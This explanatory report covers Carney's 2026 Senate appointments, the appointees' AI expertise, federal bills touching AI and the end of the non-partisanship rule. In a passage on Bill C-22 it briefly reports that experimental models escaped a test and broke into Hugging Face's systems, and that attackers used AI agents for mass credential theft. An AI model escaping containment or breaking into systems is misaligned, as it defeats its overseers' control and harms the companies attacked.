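The Prime Minister's Office credits Pitfield with expertise in AI, digital strategy, data analytics and innovation, but most of his career fits the last three better than AI. He founded and ran Data Sciences, a Canadian company that offers data analytics, research and campaign strategy. Political campaigns use such work to decide which voters to contact and what to tell them. Analysts can do it with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, or with much simpler statistics. The official biography doesn't describe the company's methods or how involved Pitfield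 was in them as chief executive.

He also worked as a consultant with IBM Canada, where he helped launch the country's first IBM Innovation Centre, and he co-founded Canada 2020, a think tank that studies innovation and economic growth. He has long invested in young Canadian technology companies. The biography doesn't name them, but if some build AI, he may have learned a lot from them and could also have a financial interest in the laws he votes on.

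Pitfield's last job before the Senate is the best evidence of his AI expertise. In *Carney names his principal secretary and a Conservative MP to Senate*, Baxter (2026) describes him as a longtime Liberal strategist who had been principal secretary since Carney took office in March 2025. Scott Reid, a former communications director to Prime Minister Paul Martin, told CP24 that Pitfield and the chief of staff headed Carney's office. Pitfield's advice there covered AI, innovation, productivity and the digital economy, and for sixteen months he was well placed to see what ministers wanted from AI policy.

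It is hard to tell from outside what that advice involved. He might have worked on safety rules for AI companies or on persuading businesses to buy more software. The other subjects on the list mostly concern economic growth, which is weak evidence for the second.

The claim of AI expertise also comes almost entirely from people who worked with Pitfield. CP24's description of his advisory work follows the official biography nearly word for word, and he had helped to run the office that published the biography. In Ankara, Carney praised Pitfield's knowledge of technology, but Pitfield was one of his closest advisers. Carney was in a good position to judge, so the claim may well be right. But it is harder for an outsider to check than a claim based on a body of work, such as Joan Petrie's hundred papers.

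Pitfield does know the Senate. He was a senior policy adviser to Jack Austin when Austin was the government's leader there. His father, Michael Pitfield, served as clerk of the Privy Council, the most senior post in the public service, before becoming a senator in 1982 on Pierre Trudeau's recommendation.

He can probably explain to other senators what the government hopes to achieve with an AI bill and how its parts fit together. There is less reason to think he could check a company's technical claims about its own system. His closeness to Carney may also limit his usefulness as a critic. Duggan reported that Lori Turnbull, a political scientist at Dalhousie University, expected him to become the prime minister's "right hand" in the Senate. A senator who helped make the government's AI policy may know its weaknesses better than any other senator but prefer not to point them out.

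### Rodney Ouellette

Ouellette is the only research scientist among the four. He is a physician with a doctorate in molecular and cellular biology, and he founded the Atlantic Cancer Research Institute in Moncton. The Prime Minister's Office says he has contributed to more than 75 peer-reviewed publications.

Ouellette's field is precision oncology, in which doctors choose treatments based partly on the molecular features of a patient's cancer. Its laboratories handle large amounts of genetic data, and many use machine learning to analyse it. He may therefore have used AI or worked with people who do, but his official biography doesn't mention it. The Marathon of Hope Cancer Centres Network's *Meet the Team Canada of Cancer Research* likewise describes him as a senior cancer researcher and the founder of the institute.

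His training would still help with some AI questions. Researchers like him, who have tried to turn laboratory findings into patient care, know that promising results often fail in practice, so he would have good reason to ask who had tested a hospital's AI system and on which patients. His background is less useful for a bill about chatbots or copyright, but he may sit until October 2040, which gives him plenty of time to learn.

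### Geeta Tucker

Tucker has worked for two large communications companies: Nortel Networks, which made telecommunications equipment, and Shaw Communications, a cable and internet provider. The Prime Minister's Office describes her senior jobs at these companies and at Agriteam Canada, a consulting firm, as finance, strategy, communications and corporate affairs, none of which involves designing products. Her Bachelor of Mathematics and Chartered Accountancy from the University of Waterloo suggests that she is comfortable with numbers, which is useful for reading AI research, but it doesn't show that she has done any.

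Tucker's experience of regulation is more relevant. From 2019 to 2026 she was president and chief executive of CPA Manitoba, the province's professional body for accountants, and represented the profession on regulation, education and professional standards. Some proposals for AI law would require outside auditors to inspect companies' systems. Tucker should understand practical questions such as who qualifies as an auditor and who pays. She would have to learn from others what an AI audit should measure.

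The early argument about Tucker's appointment was over her ties to Manitoba, not technology. *Carney’s pick for Manitoba senator called a curious choice* (Sanders, 2026) reported that some experienced politicians and academics were surprised because she had moved to the province only in 2019. Don Plett, a retired Conservative senator from Manitoba, had not heard of her before that week and doubted that she knew the province well enough to represent it. Tucker replied the next day that she had learned enough about Manitoba in seven years to make a difference (*Incoming senator touts reconciliation efforts, commitment to Manitoba*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The Board asks its applicants for two years of residence, well under her seven. She may sit until May 2046, longer than all but three of the other sitting senators.

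### Richard Martel

Before politics, Martel worked in education and hockey. He has degrees in teaching and physical education, and he coached in the Quebec Major Junior Hockey League for most of the years from 1990 to 2011.

He entered the House of Commons in 2018 and won three more elections. According to his biography from the Prime Minister's Office, he served as the Conservatives' defence critic, Quebec lieutenant, and spokesman on sport and regional economic development, and sat on the defence and natural resources committees. The biography doesn't mention any military uses of AI, though a defence critic may well come across them.

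Richard Martel's member page on the House of Commons website records 456 committee interventions in one session, and the few it displays include some at the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. That committee deals with many subjects besides AI, and speaking there does not make a member an expert in any of them. Martel sponsored no bills in that session.

Martel has eight years of practice in questioning ministers and working in committees, which a new senator from a laboratory or an accounting body lacks. He could probably explain to Ouellette the procedure for turning a worry about medical AI into an amendment.

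### How Carney chose them

Carney said in May that he would take the Advisory Board's advice into account, but his spokesperson confirmed to Duggan in July that Carney had selected Pitfield and Martel himself.

The spokesperson's confirmation did not cover Ouellette or Tucker, so the evidence about them is indirect. When Trudeau appointed Duncan Wilson in 2025, the Prime Minister's Office said that the Board had recommended him. Carney made no such statement about any of the four people he named in July. The Board also had no members from New Brunswick or Manitoba that spring, so it could not have drawn up a new list for either province in the normal way. Carney might still have found one of the names on an older list or among earlier applications. The blogger noahzon's statement that Carney chose all four without the Board's advice is well supported for Pitfield and Martel and plausible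 for the other two.

In his defence, Carney told reporters in Ankara that he looked at "the Senate as a whole" and at its competencies. He said familiarity with government and legislative processes was helpful, "but we want some core competencies in there as well". On this reasoning, a former hockey coach who understands Parliament and a technology adviser who understands the government's plans can both be sensible choices, as long as each brings something other senators lack.

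Carney's argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if he had named the missing competencies before choosing the people. Without a list, almost any successful career can count as evidence of a missing competency. His argument also makes the value of Pitfield's appointment depend on what the other senators already knew about AI.

### What sitting senators already knew

The Senate was already interested in AI before July. Earlier in 2026, Katherine Hay, an Ontario senator whom Trudeau appointed in 2025, told colleagues that three Senate committees were studying it. According to the Senate of Canada's record of her speech, she suspected that some senators were at "Olympic level" and others in "Little League, where I happily play with AI". This was a friendly guess, not a survey, but it is useful because she worked with them.

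Hay responded by organising *AI Explained*, four briefings over four months for members of both houses and their staff. The first took place on 24 March. In her statement that day, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she recalled that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, had planned to open with five to eight minutes of remarks but spoke for 45. On a four-month schedule, the series would have ended before any of Carney's appointees took a seat. An appointment adds one person, while a briefing can reach dozens at once, though it cannot turn senators into specialists.

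Colin Deacon of Nova Scotia has a longer record on the subject than most. He was an entrepreneur before Trudeau appointed him in 2018, and as a senator he has taken up data and privacy policy. When the government previewed new legislation on AI and privacy, he complained that Canada was still at the "wrong end of the data vacuum" (The Hill Times, *Canada remains at the ‘wrong end of the data vacuum’*). His expertise is closest to Pitfield's, since both approach AI through business and policy, although Pitfield advised the people making the government's plans and Deacon commented on them from outside.

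Rosa Galvez, a Quebec senator since 2016, has a stronger technical background than any of the four appointees except perhaps Ouellette. The Government of Canada's *Committee Member Biographies* describes her as an environmental engineer with a doctorate from McGill University who has taught at Université Laval as a professor since 1994. She specialises in decontaminating water and soil, and she studied the oil spill at Lac-Mégantic, the Quebec town where a train carrying crude oil derailed in 2013. Her field has little to do with machine learning, but she is used to risk assessments and technical evidence. She joined the Senate under the original 2016 criteria, which gave no special preference to emerging subjects.

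These three are examples from the 88 senators sitting alongside Carney's appointees at the end of October, and others may also have relevant careers. They show that the Senate was already familiar with AI policy before Pitfield arrived. He added recent experience of how Carney's government makes that policy, and Ouellette added a second kind of scientific training. Neither man's biography includes building AI models or testing them for dangerous behaviour, so the July appointments did little for a committee that wants a colleague who has done that work.

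### Taking their seats

Ouellette and Tucker became senators on 9 July, Martel on 24 July and Pitfield on 18 September. Quebec's extra rule about Senate divisions may explain why Martel and Pitfield took longer. Martel comes from Chicoutimi but represents Rougemont, and Pitfield, a Montrealer, represents De la Durantaye.

Martel first sat without a group. Leo Housakos, the Conservative leader in the Senate, had welcomed his appointment and hoped to recruit him. Martel rejoined the Conservatives on 6 October, giving them 13 senators, one more than in July. The other three appointees had not joined a group by the end of October. Being outside a group can affect their work on AI, because the groups largely decide which senators sit on which committees, and senators outside them have less say in those decisions.

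Pitfield had been in the Senate for six weeks by then, so it was too early to judge from his conduct there whether he would use his knowledge of AI to question the government's bills or to help pass them.

### The seats still empty

In July, the government expected five more vacancies, and all five had opened by 7 October, when Raymonde Saint-Germain of Quebec reached the retirement age. These five, the six seats left unfilled in July and the two unexpected vacancies in Saskatchewan make up the 13 seats that were empty at the end of October.

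| Province | Left over in July | Expected retirements | Unexpected vacancies | Empty at the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ontario | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Saskatchewan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| British Columbia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Manitoba | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nova Scotia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |

The oldest vacancy, in the Quebec division of Stadacona, dates from June 2025. More than half of the empty seats are in Quebec and Ontario. Both provinces have large AI research communities, in Montreal and in Toronto and Waterloo, so Carney has openings where he could most easily find an AI specialist.

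Five more senators must retire between April and August 2027: two from Ontario and one each from Quebec, Saskatchewan and Manitoba. If nobody else leaves early, Carney will have 18 seats to fill by then, about a sixth of the chamber. If one in four of those appointees has some AI experience, as in July, he would add four or five more people like Pitfield, but July's four appointments are far too few to establish a rate.

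## What can senators do about AI law?

Canada had no general AI law in force in early December 2026, and the government was not planning one. Senators can still influence AI rules by amending bills on related subjects, proposing their own bills, and questioning ministers and experts. Knowledge of AI probably matters most in committee, where one or two votes can decide an amendment.

### Federal AI law in December 2026

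Trudeau's government tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The government introduced the bill in June 2022, and it was still before the Commons industry committee when Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and any unfinished bills, so C-27 lapsed along with C-26 on cybersecurity and C-63 on online harms, according to a Mondaq review of the year. C-27 never reached the Senate, so senators had no chance to amend it.

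Carney's government decided not to revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Its national strategy, AI for All, came out on 4 June 2026 and relies on privacy and online safety laws instead. The law firm Fasken (2026) described the new privacy bill as reform "without a stand-alone AI statute". Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* quoted a lawyer who expected industry to welcome the absence of a bill like the Act.

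The main bills that touch AI, or the security problems it worsens, had reached different stages:

| Bill | Connection with AI | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| C-34, online safety | Duties for companies that run AI chatbots | Commons heritage committee, 5 December |
| C-36, privacy | Rules for personal data; a right to have deepfakes deleted | Second reading in the Commons, July |
| C-22, lawful access | AI could help attackers reach data that the bill makes companies keep | Passed by the Senate with amendments on 3 December; back in the Commons |
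| Cybersecurity legislation | Protection against attacks, including those that use AI | Passed by early October |
| S-252, a senator's bill on sexual exploitation online | Consent to pornographic material, which could matter for deepfakes | Second reading in the Senate, 30 October |

C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, comes closest to regulating AI directly. It is best known for banning social media accounts for children under 16, but would also require chatbot companies to act "responsibly". According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), companies would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

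C-34 would leave many of those details to regulations. The law professor Michael Geist, a frequent critic of the government's technology bills, counted dozens of key issues deferred this way. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, also reported that the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had defended the bill before the committee. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), MediaPolicy.ca expected changes to the bill.

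If C-34 reaches the Senate, a senator who has tested chatbots could ask whether companies must check their crisis protocols in long conversations as well as with single questions. An amendment could then put that requirement in the Act instead of leaving it to a later regulation.

Bill C-36 is the third attempt in six years to modernise federal privacy law for businesses, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). AI minister Evan Solomon said it would give Canadians a right to deletion that covers deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio (CFJC Today's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026)). The government introduced the bill on 15 June, and in July its official page, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), still showed no debate at second reading.

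Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission, and C-36 would add data protection to its work. Senators who study either bill will need to ask whether one body can handle both jobs, and whether it will employ people who can examine an AI system.

Cybersecurity is the only subject on which Parliament has passed a replacement for a bill lost in January 2025. Holland (2026), in *Cybersecurity legislation has passed. Now the real work begins*, noted that AI-enabled attacks had been growing while politicians debated the legislation. Holland is president of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages the .ca domain.

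### Where knowledge can change a bill

When a bill arrives from the Commons, senators first debate its general purpose at second reading. A committee then questions witnesses and goes through the text clause by clause, voting on amendments. The full Senate debates the result and can amend it further before the final vote at third reading.

At second reading, a senator who is an AI expert can tell colleagues which problems the committee should examine. In committee, she can notice when a company's answer sounds reassuring but doesn't address the question, and she can draft an amendment that engineers could follow. At third reading, she can correct a mistaken comparison before the vote.

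Senators can attend and ask questions at meetings of committees they don't belong to, but only members can vote. Yuen Pau Woo and Andrew Cardozo took part in the social affairs committee's AI study without being members. This access helps a new senator who sits outside the Senate's groups, although she still can't vote if the committee splits evenly.

A committee can also attach observations to its report on a bill. These are comments to the government or the public, with no legal force. They can be useful when members agree on a problem but not on how to fix it.

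### Bill C-22: a worked example

One senator used recent evidence about AI to question C-22, the lawful access bill, although it is not an AI law. A committee later changed one of the passages he had questioned.

The Commons completed the bill's committee stage, report stage and third reading all on 18 June, and capped the clause-by-clause review at 30 minutes (Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026)). The Senate received the bill the same day.

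Part 2 of the bill would let the government require communications companies to maintain technical means of access for the authorities and to keep some metadata for up to six months. Metadata is information about a communication, such as when and where someone sent it, rather than its content. Members of the Commons had added a safeguard that a company need not obey a requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability" in its service, but the value of this safeguard depended on how the bill defined that term.

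In *Bill C-22*, a speech on 8 October 2026, Woo argued that events since the Commons vote had changed the evidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Google described an attacker who had used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Woo worried that a system built for the police would attract intruders, and that AI was making intruders faster. Woo did not say that AI had broken strong encryption.

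Woo raised two problems with the definition. It based the assessment of a risk on recognised international technical standards, and Woo asked what would happen when an AI system exposed a weakness that no standard had anticipated. It also excluded certain risks that affect only people whose data the authorities may lawfully obtain, and Woo asked how anyone could be confident that a weakness would stay confined to one target.

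These were good technical questions, but Woo is not an engineer. Before joining the Senate he ran the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research organisation. For his speech he relied on published incident reports, a briefing by the Privacy Commissioner and a brief from civil liberties researchers. A careful senator with good staff can evidently do this kind of work without having built an AI system. Woo named the specialists who should testify, including engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI evaluators METR and Transluce.

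The Senate's national security committee held its hearings in November. Geist testified on the opening panel and, in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (2026), set out what he had asked for:

- removing the duty to keep metadata, or limiting it to 30 days;
- removing the exclusion from the definition of systemic vulnerability, and stating that no order may force a company to weaken encryption;
- narrowing the orders that let police find out who a subscriber is.

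Police organisations wanted no further changes and opposed a rule that requirements must be "necessary and proportionate". Apple and Google were among the last witnesses, on 23 November. The committee began its clause-by-clause review less than 24 hours later, so Geist (2026) suspected in *No Compromise* that senators had drafted their amendments before hearing these witnesses. If so, even good questions to them came too late to shape the first drafts.

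Over two days, the committee voted on 19 amendments and adopted 11. Six of the 11 came from the bill's Senate sponsor, Baltej Dhillon, a retired national police officer. The government supported those six and two technical corrections. The other three passed despite Dhillon's objections, according to Geist (2026) in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. The table lists the closest and most important votes.

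| Proposal | Where | Yes–no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers must be satisfied that each requirement is necessary and proportionate | Committee | 10–2 | Adopted |
| Revise the definition of systemic vulnerability | Committee | 8–5 | Adopted |
| Require an annual report on orders for subscriber information | Committee | 7–6 | Adopted |
| Reopen debate on limiting which metadata companies must keep | Committee | 6–6 | Failed |
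| Bar orders that would make companies weaken encryption | Full Senate | 13–49 | Failed |

The new definition no longer requires a risk to be based on recognised international standards. A company could therefore rely on a newly discovered flaw, including one found by an AI system, before any standards body had documented it. This fixed the first of the two problems Woo raised, but the committee did not fix the second, because it kept the exclusion for people under a warrant. Woo's speech may not have caused the change, since Geist and other witnesses had also pressed senators about encryption. But the speech shows that a senator could identify a real weakness in the text seven weeks before the committee acted.

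The tied vote shows how little time senators had to explain an amendment. Colin Deacon, the former entrepreneur who follows data policy, had proposed that companies keep only metadata they already collect. The committee defeated this on the first day. The next morning he asked to reopen the question, because colleagues had told him they "did not fully understand" his arguments in the rush of the previous night. Two senators who had voted against him, including the chair, supported reopening it, but the vote was tied and the request failed. With one more vote, the committee would have voted on his amendment again after a clearer explanation, though it might still have defeated it.

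The final debate on 3 December had a similar problem. Woo proposed barring any order under Part 2 that would force a company to weaken encryption. Senator Pierre Dalphond, who opposed the change, pointed out that the bill's decryption clause followed an American law and asked why Canada should demand less of companies such as Apple and Signal. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, answered that the American law covers telephone and internet carriers but excludes messaging services. A senator who knew this could have said so before the vote, but with a margin of 36 votes, it probably would not have changed the result.

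Geist had campaigned for several of these amendments, so he is not a neutral judge of which ones were improvements, but the vote counts do not depend on his view. Reevely also reported in *Senators vote to rein in the Liberals’ lawful-access bill* (2026) that the committee's amendments would bar orders to install monitoring systems where there was a "credible risk" to secured data.

### What the Commons can do with an amendment

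The Senate passed C-22 by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, and sent it back to the Commons with amendments. Dale Smith had predicted that the government's representative would persuade senators to drop the amendments, but they did not do so at that stage.

MPs can accept each Senate amendment, reject it or replace it with different wording. If they accept every amendment, the bill is ready for royal assent, the Governor General's formal approval. If not, they send a message to the Senate, which can accept the Commons' decision or insist on its own version. The bill can go back and forth until both houses agree on the same text, and it dies if an election or prorogation comes first.

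Senators usually give way when the House of Commons rejects their amendments. In 2023, for example, the Senate adopted a change to the Online Streaming Act, proposed by senators Paula Simons and Julie Miville-Dechêne, that was meant to keep ordinary users' uploads out of broadcasting regulation. The Commons rejected it, and the Senate then let the bill pass without it.

The Commons had not responded to the C-22 amendments by 4 December. The government opposed the "necessary and proportionate" rule, which Geist considered the most important amendment, so it is the most likely to fail.

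An AI expert in the Senate therefore has good reason to talk to the minister's officials before the committee votes. If she can persuade them that a definition won't work, the bill's sponsor may propose the correction, and the Commons will almost certainly accept it. She is more likely to change the law this way than by defeating the government in a vote, though her work will be less visible.

### Bills that senators write

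A senator can also introduce her own bill. It could, for example, require AI companies to publish the results of their safety tests, but it could not fund a government laboratory to repeat them, because spending bills must start in the Commons. Getting her bill through the Commons would be hard, since members give little time to bills that do not come from the government.

A senator's bill can become law even if the cabinet opposes it, as the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act did in 2017. James Cowan championed that bill before he joined the Advisory Board. It banned only a few specific practices, such as requiring someone to take a genetic test to get a contract. An AI bill of similar scope would probably have a better chance than a senator's attempt to replace the whole Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

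The most recent AI-related example is Bill S-252, introduced on 20 October 2026. The Parliament of Canada's list of bills gives its subject as consent to pornographic material. On 30 October, the bill was still at second reading in the Senate.

### The Senate's own studies of AI

Senators can examine a subject without waiting for a bill. In 2025 they debated AI in an inquiry, which does not end in a vote. One speech, which the Progressive Senate Group published as *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for "binding rules" on transparency, liability and civil rights.

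On 14 April 2026 the whole Senate questioned Solomon about AI. The Senate's report of the session records only that senators heard from the minister. Such sessions are useful mainly because senators can quote a minister's answers to good questions later, when a bill arrives.

Three committees also studied AI that spring. The transport and communications committee looked at the technology sector (*Evidence*, 2026). The human rights committee studied work and inequality, and concluded in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that AI's net effect on jobs was unclear but that it might reduce entry-level work for young people. The committee was also concerned about surveillance of employees, discrimination by algorithms and the lack of ways to hold anyone accountable.

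The Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology conducted the broadest study. Between February and May 2026, it held six meetings, heard 29 witnesses and received 28 written submissions. The witnesses included Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern machine learning, and Michelle Ponti, a paediatrician who spoke about children's exposure to AI. Many experts, including some who invented important AI techniques, warned the committee that systems approaching superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. The committee listed emergency planning for that threat as a possible subject for the study's next phase.

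Their interim report in June made seven recommendations. Several concerned AI education, jobs, inclusion and control over Canadian data. The fifth was the most important for legislation. It called on the government to "urgently" create a comprehensive legal framework, with:

- risk-based testing before companies release AI systems;
- an independent regulator with power to enforce the rules;
- a precautionary approach, in which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay action against serious harm;
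- enough flexibility to respond quickly to new technology.

This recommendation is a much bigger step than C-34, which covers chatbots but not AI in general. It is still only an outline, without details on which systems would need testing or what result should stop a release. Its principles include both precaution and flexibility, which can conflict when a company wants to launch a product whose risks nobody has measured. A member who had tested AI systems could help the committee turn these principles into rules.

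Such a member could also check the report's examples. Its list of foreign laws that Canada might learn from includes California's SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators can learn from a failed bill, but they should know that nobody has ever had to comply with it. The list also includes SB 53, a California law that did take effect.

The government has taken some steps that match this advice but hasn't adopted the central recommendation. Its June strategy agreed with the committee on creating AI jobs and on international cooperation, but the government developed the strategy separately and released it before the committee's report, so the agreement doesn't show that senators influenced it. C-34 and C-36 also address some of the same issues with online harm and personal data.

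The committee said it hoped to use what it had learned to examine C-34 in depth. Its final report on AI is due by 31 December 2026.

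## Why was the end of the non-partisanship rule criticised?

Most critics of the July change feared that Carney would fill the Senate with people from his own party, who would pass his bills with little resistance. Others worried about business influence, because the government also wanted senators with expertise in "strategic industries", and those industries might have a stake in the laws the senators vote on. The critics said little about technology.

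### A return to patronage

The pollster Nik Nanos told CP24 that the change was "a down payment on the Senate returning to what it was once before". In May, Marilou McPhedran had expected something like it. She told The Canadian Press that patronage was a much more efficient way to govern and that Carney was "nothing if not efficient". She most feared what Canadians would see in three to five years.

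Pitfield's appointment is the best evidence for this complaint. Wells (2026), in *Did somebody say "red" chamber?*, described the stir in Ottawa at the end of March, when the Globe and Mail reported, citing two sources, that Carney might send Pitfield, his principal secretary, to the Senate to push legislation through. The story doesn't prove what Carney wanted, but people in Ottawa were evidently discussing Pitfield as a manager of government bills three months before Carney defended him as an expert on technology.

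Martel's appointment is harder to describe as patronage, because he came from the opposition. But his departure opened a Commons seat that the Liberals had a chance of winning. He had held it in 2025 with 34.1% of the vote, about three points ahead of both the Liberals and the Bloc Québécois. Nanos pointed out that the appointment could make Carney look non-partisan while giving him a chance at another seat.

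Thomas, a political scientist, thought commentators had judged too quickly. Before judging the change, he wanted to know what partisan mix Carney planned for the Senate and how independent of the government it would remain. By the end of October there was little evidence on either question, because only Martel had joined a Senate group and nobody had yet been appointed through the revived Board.

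The government defended the change by saying that people who have held elected office or party jobs know how laws are made. Gary O'Brien, the clerk of the Senate from 2009 to 2015, gave a better argument for parties in CJME's July explainer. He said that parties sort and rank amendments, and that without parties, senators had sometimes proposed so many amendments that it was hard to tell which ones mattered to the Senate. The rushed committee votes on C-22 suggest he has a point. But any organised group can rank its amendments, so this is an argument for stronger Senate groups more than for partisan senators.

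### How much the old rule prevented

The blogger noahzon doubted that the old rule had been much of a barrier, given the former Liberal politicians whom Trudeau appointed under it.

Donation records support him. In *The Effect of Trudeau's New Senate Selection Process in Perspective*, Heard (2019) checked them for donations by the 50 senators Trudeau appointed before the 2019 election, and found that 16 (32%) had given money to the Liberals or run for them, federally or provincially. Only three had ties exclusively to other parties. The share with Liberal ties rose from about 27% of appointees in 2016–17 to 38% in 2018–19. Marc Gold, who later became the Government Representative, had given the federal Liberals nearly $55,000 since 2004, along with smaller sums to the Conservatives and others.

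Heard could count only donors and candidates, so he would have missed loyal volunteers who never gave money. Some of the donors had given only a few hundred dollars. Even so, the non-partisanship criterion didn't stop a prime minister from preferring supporters of his own party.

The non-partisanship rule didn't bind senators after their appointment. Jim Quinn, who became a senator under Trudeau's process in 2021, joined the Conservative caucus the day after Carney's announcement, as Duggan reported.

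Two months earlier, the advocacy group Democracy Watch had criticised the old process for a different reason. In *Trudeau's Senate appointment process was as partisan as ever* (2026), its co-founder Duff Conacher called it a "partisan charade" because the prime minister chose the Board's members and could ignore their advice in secret. The group would prefer to abolish the Senate. If the Senate remains, one of its proposals is for an independent committee to find one to three candidates for each seat and an all-party committee to choose among them by consensus.

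Carney did the opposite by asking the Board for longer lists. Democracy Watch's plan would restrict a prime minister far more than any wording in the criteria. But for that reason, it might count as a change to the method of selecting senators, which Parliament can't make alone.

The old rule required a promise from applicants, and it also made a prime minister who appointed a party donor look inconsistent. A prime minister no longer has to explain such a choice, which is a small but real loss.

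### How Trudeau's senators voted

If the old process produced independent senators, their votes should show it. *Birds of a Feather?* (VandenBeukel, Cochrane and Godbout, 2021) uses every recorded Senate vote from 2011 to 2019, under Harper's Conservative government and then in Trudeau's first term, to calculate how often each senator voted the same way as the government's leader or representative. The table gives the average for each group.

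| Senators | Voted with the government, 2011–2015 (Conservative) | Voted with the government, 2015–2019 (Liberal) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Over 96% | 21.5% |
| Liberals | 2.8% | 78.3% |
| Independent Senators Group | Did not exist | 83.4% |

Voting along party lines became less common on all sides, but the independents supported Trudeau's government more often than the senators who still called themselves Liberals. Trudeau's appointees supported it 84.8% of the time. One of them, David Adams Richards, left the Independent Senators Group because he thought it was too willing to support the Liberal agenda.

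In a later count, *Is the Senate a Truly Independent Chamber?*, Clinton (2024) found that Trudeau's appointees had backed the government slightly less often, 78.5% of the time, in final votes on 38 government bills in the Parliament that began in 2021. He saw a clear political preference, "but it's hardly slavish hackery".

These percentages are easy to misread because they don't show why senators voted as they did. An independent senator may vote for a bill because she likes it, because she owes the prime minister her seat, or because she thinks an unelected chamber should defer to an elected one. Yuen Pau Woo, who then led the Independent Senators Group, defended the third reason in *The Senate of Canada is up on its hind legs*, a 2018 Maclean's article by the political scientist David Moscrop. Woo said the public would wonder what was happening in Ottawa if independents voted against the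 government most of the time.

Recorded votes are also a small and unusual sample. VandenBeukel and his co-authors estimate that only 10 to 15% of Senate votes in these years were recorded. Two senators must request a recorded vote, and they may do so to embarrass the other side. Most of the rest are voice votes, in which the Speaker judges which side is louder and nobody records how each senator voted.

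Heard used voting records to test the critics' assumption that past party ties make senators vote as the government wants. Trudeau appointees with Liberal ties voted with the government slightly more often than his other appointees, but the correlation was weak (0.21), and with so few senators it could easily have been chance. All of them were appointed under a rule that asked for non-partisanship, so senators appointed without that rule may behave differently.

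Senators who vote with the Liberals under a Liberal prime minister might be loyal to the party, or they might defer to whichever party is in government. Only a change to a Conservative government would show which, and this hasn't been tested because the Liberals have held power since 2015.

### How often they changed bills

The record on amendments is more favourable. Heard found that the Senate amended 29 of the 84 government bills it received from the Commons between 2015 and 2019. Eighteen were routine spending bills, which senators by custom do not amend. Excluding those, the rate was about 45%, more than twice that of any session since 1997, and it rose above 50% in 2018 and 2019, as the independents became a majority. If Trudeau's appointees had been there only to help his government, the rate should have fallen as their numbers grew.

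Senators also paid more attention to bills that the government had hurried through the Commons. They amended half of the bills on which ministers had limited MPs' debate, but only 30% of the others (again excluding spending bills). Nearly all of these amendments served as advice. When the Commons replied to an amendment, senators insisted on their own version only once, over a transport bill, and then backed down.

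McCallion (2022), in *From Private Influence to Public Amendment?*, counted amendments by who proposed them. Senators moved 111 amendments to government bills in the 2011–2015 Parliament and adopted 11. In the next Parliament they moved 640 and adopted 495. Some of those came from the government, which often asks a bill's Senate sponsor to fix a mistake. McCallion removed the amendments moved by sponsors and by the Government Representative's team, which left 359. The success rate for opposition amendments rose from 3% to 62%, so the independents were willing to side with Conservatives on details.

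McCallion also interviewed 23 current and former senators in 2019. One of them explained why independents might amend a Liberal bill and then vote for it. They knew that the Conservatives would oppose it at the final vote, and they didn't want to cause "an accidental defeat".

Five senators she interviewed who had sat in a government caucus said that they used to get bills changed there, in private. Nobody can check this, because caucus meetings are secret, and one former member of the Conservative caucus said that dissent was unwelcome. But if the five are right, part of the increase in amendments came from senators doing in public what they used to do in private. The reverse could happen under Carney. A senator close to the prime minister might get a bad clause removed from an AI bill with a phone call, and no count of amendments would include it.

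The rate fell in the 2019–2021 Parliament, when the Senate amended two of 31 government bills, or about 7%, the same rate as under Harper. McCallion blames the pandemic, which severely restricted committee meetings. That is plausible, but it means the highest figures come from only one normal Parliament.

A less favourable article in the Canadian Parliamentary Review, *Senate Public Bills as "Excellent Policy Value" for Canadians*, describes the independent majority as "largely deferential and timid" and suggests that many senators have turned to other interests, including outside professional work. Senators have written more bills of their own, and *Senate Public Bills in Canada* (2025) counts a record 92 in the 2021–2025 session.

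The two kinds of evidence are fairly consistent. Trudeau's senators were independent enough to rewrite parts of a bill but usually unwilling to defeat it. AI experts probably need the independence to amend bills more than the independence to defeat them, since their knowledge is mostly relevant to the details.

### Would Carney's bills pass more easily?

Nanos thought Carney's thin majority in the Commons gave him a reason to want a more cooperative Senate. Each bill the Senate amends needs another Commons vote, which is riskier for a government with few votes to spare.

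The journalist Rachel Gilmore went further, calling the change a step towards "taming" the Senate, which she described as the only place where anyone still questioned Carney's legislation. That overstates it, since the Commons heritage committee held hearings on the online safety bill in the autumn. But the Senate did make most of the serious revisions to the lawful access bill, which MPs had rushed through.

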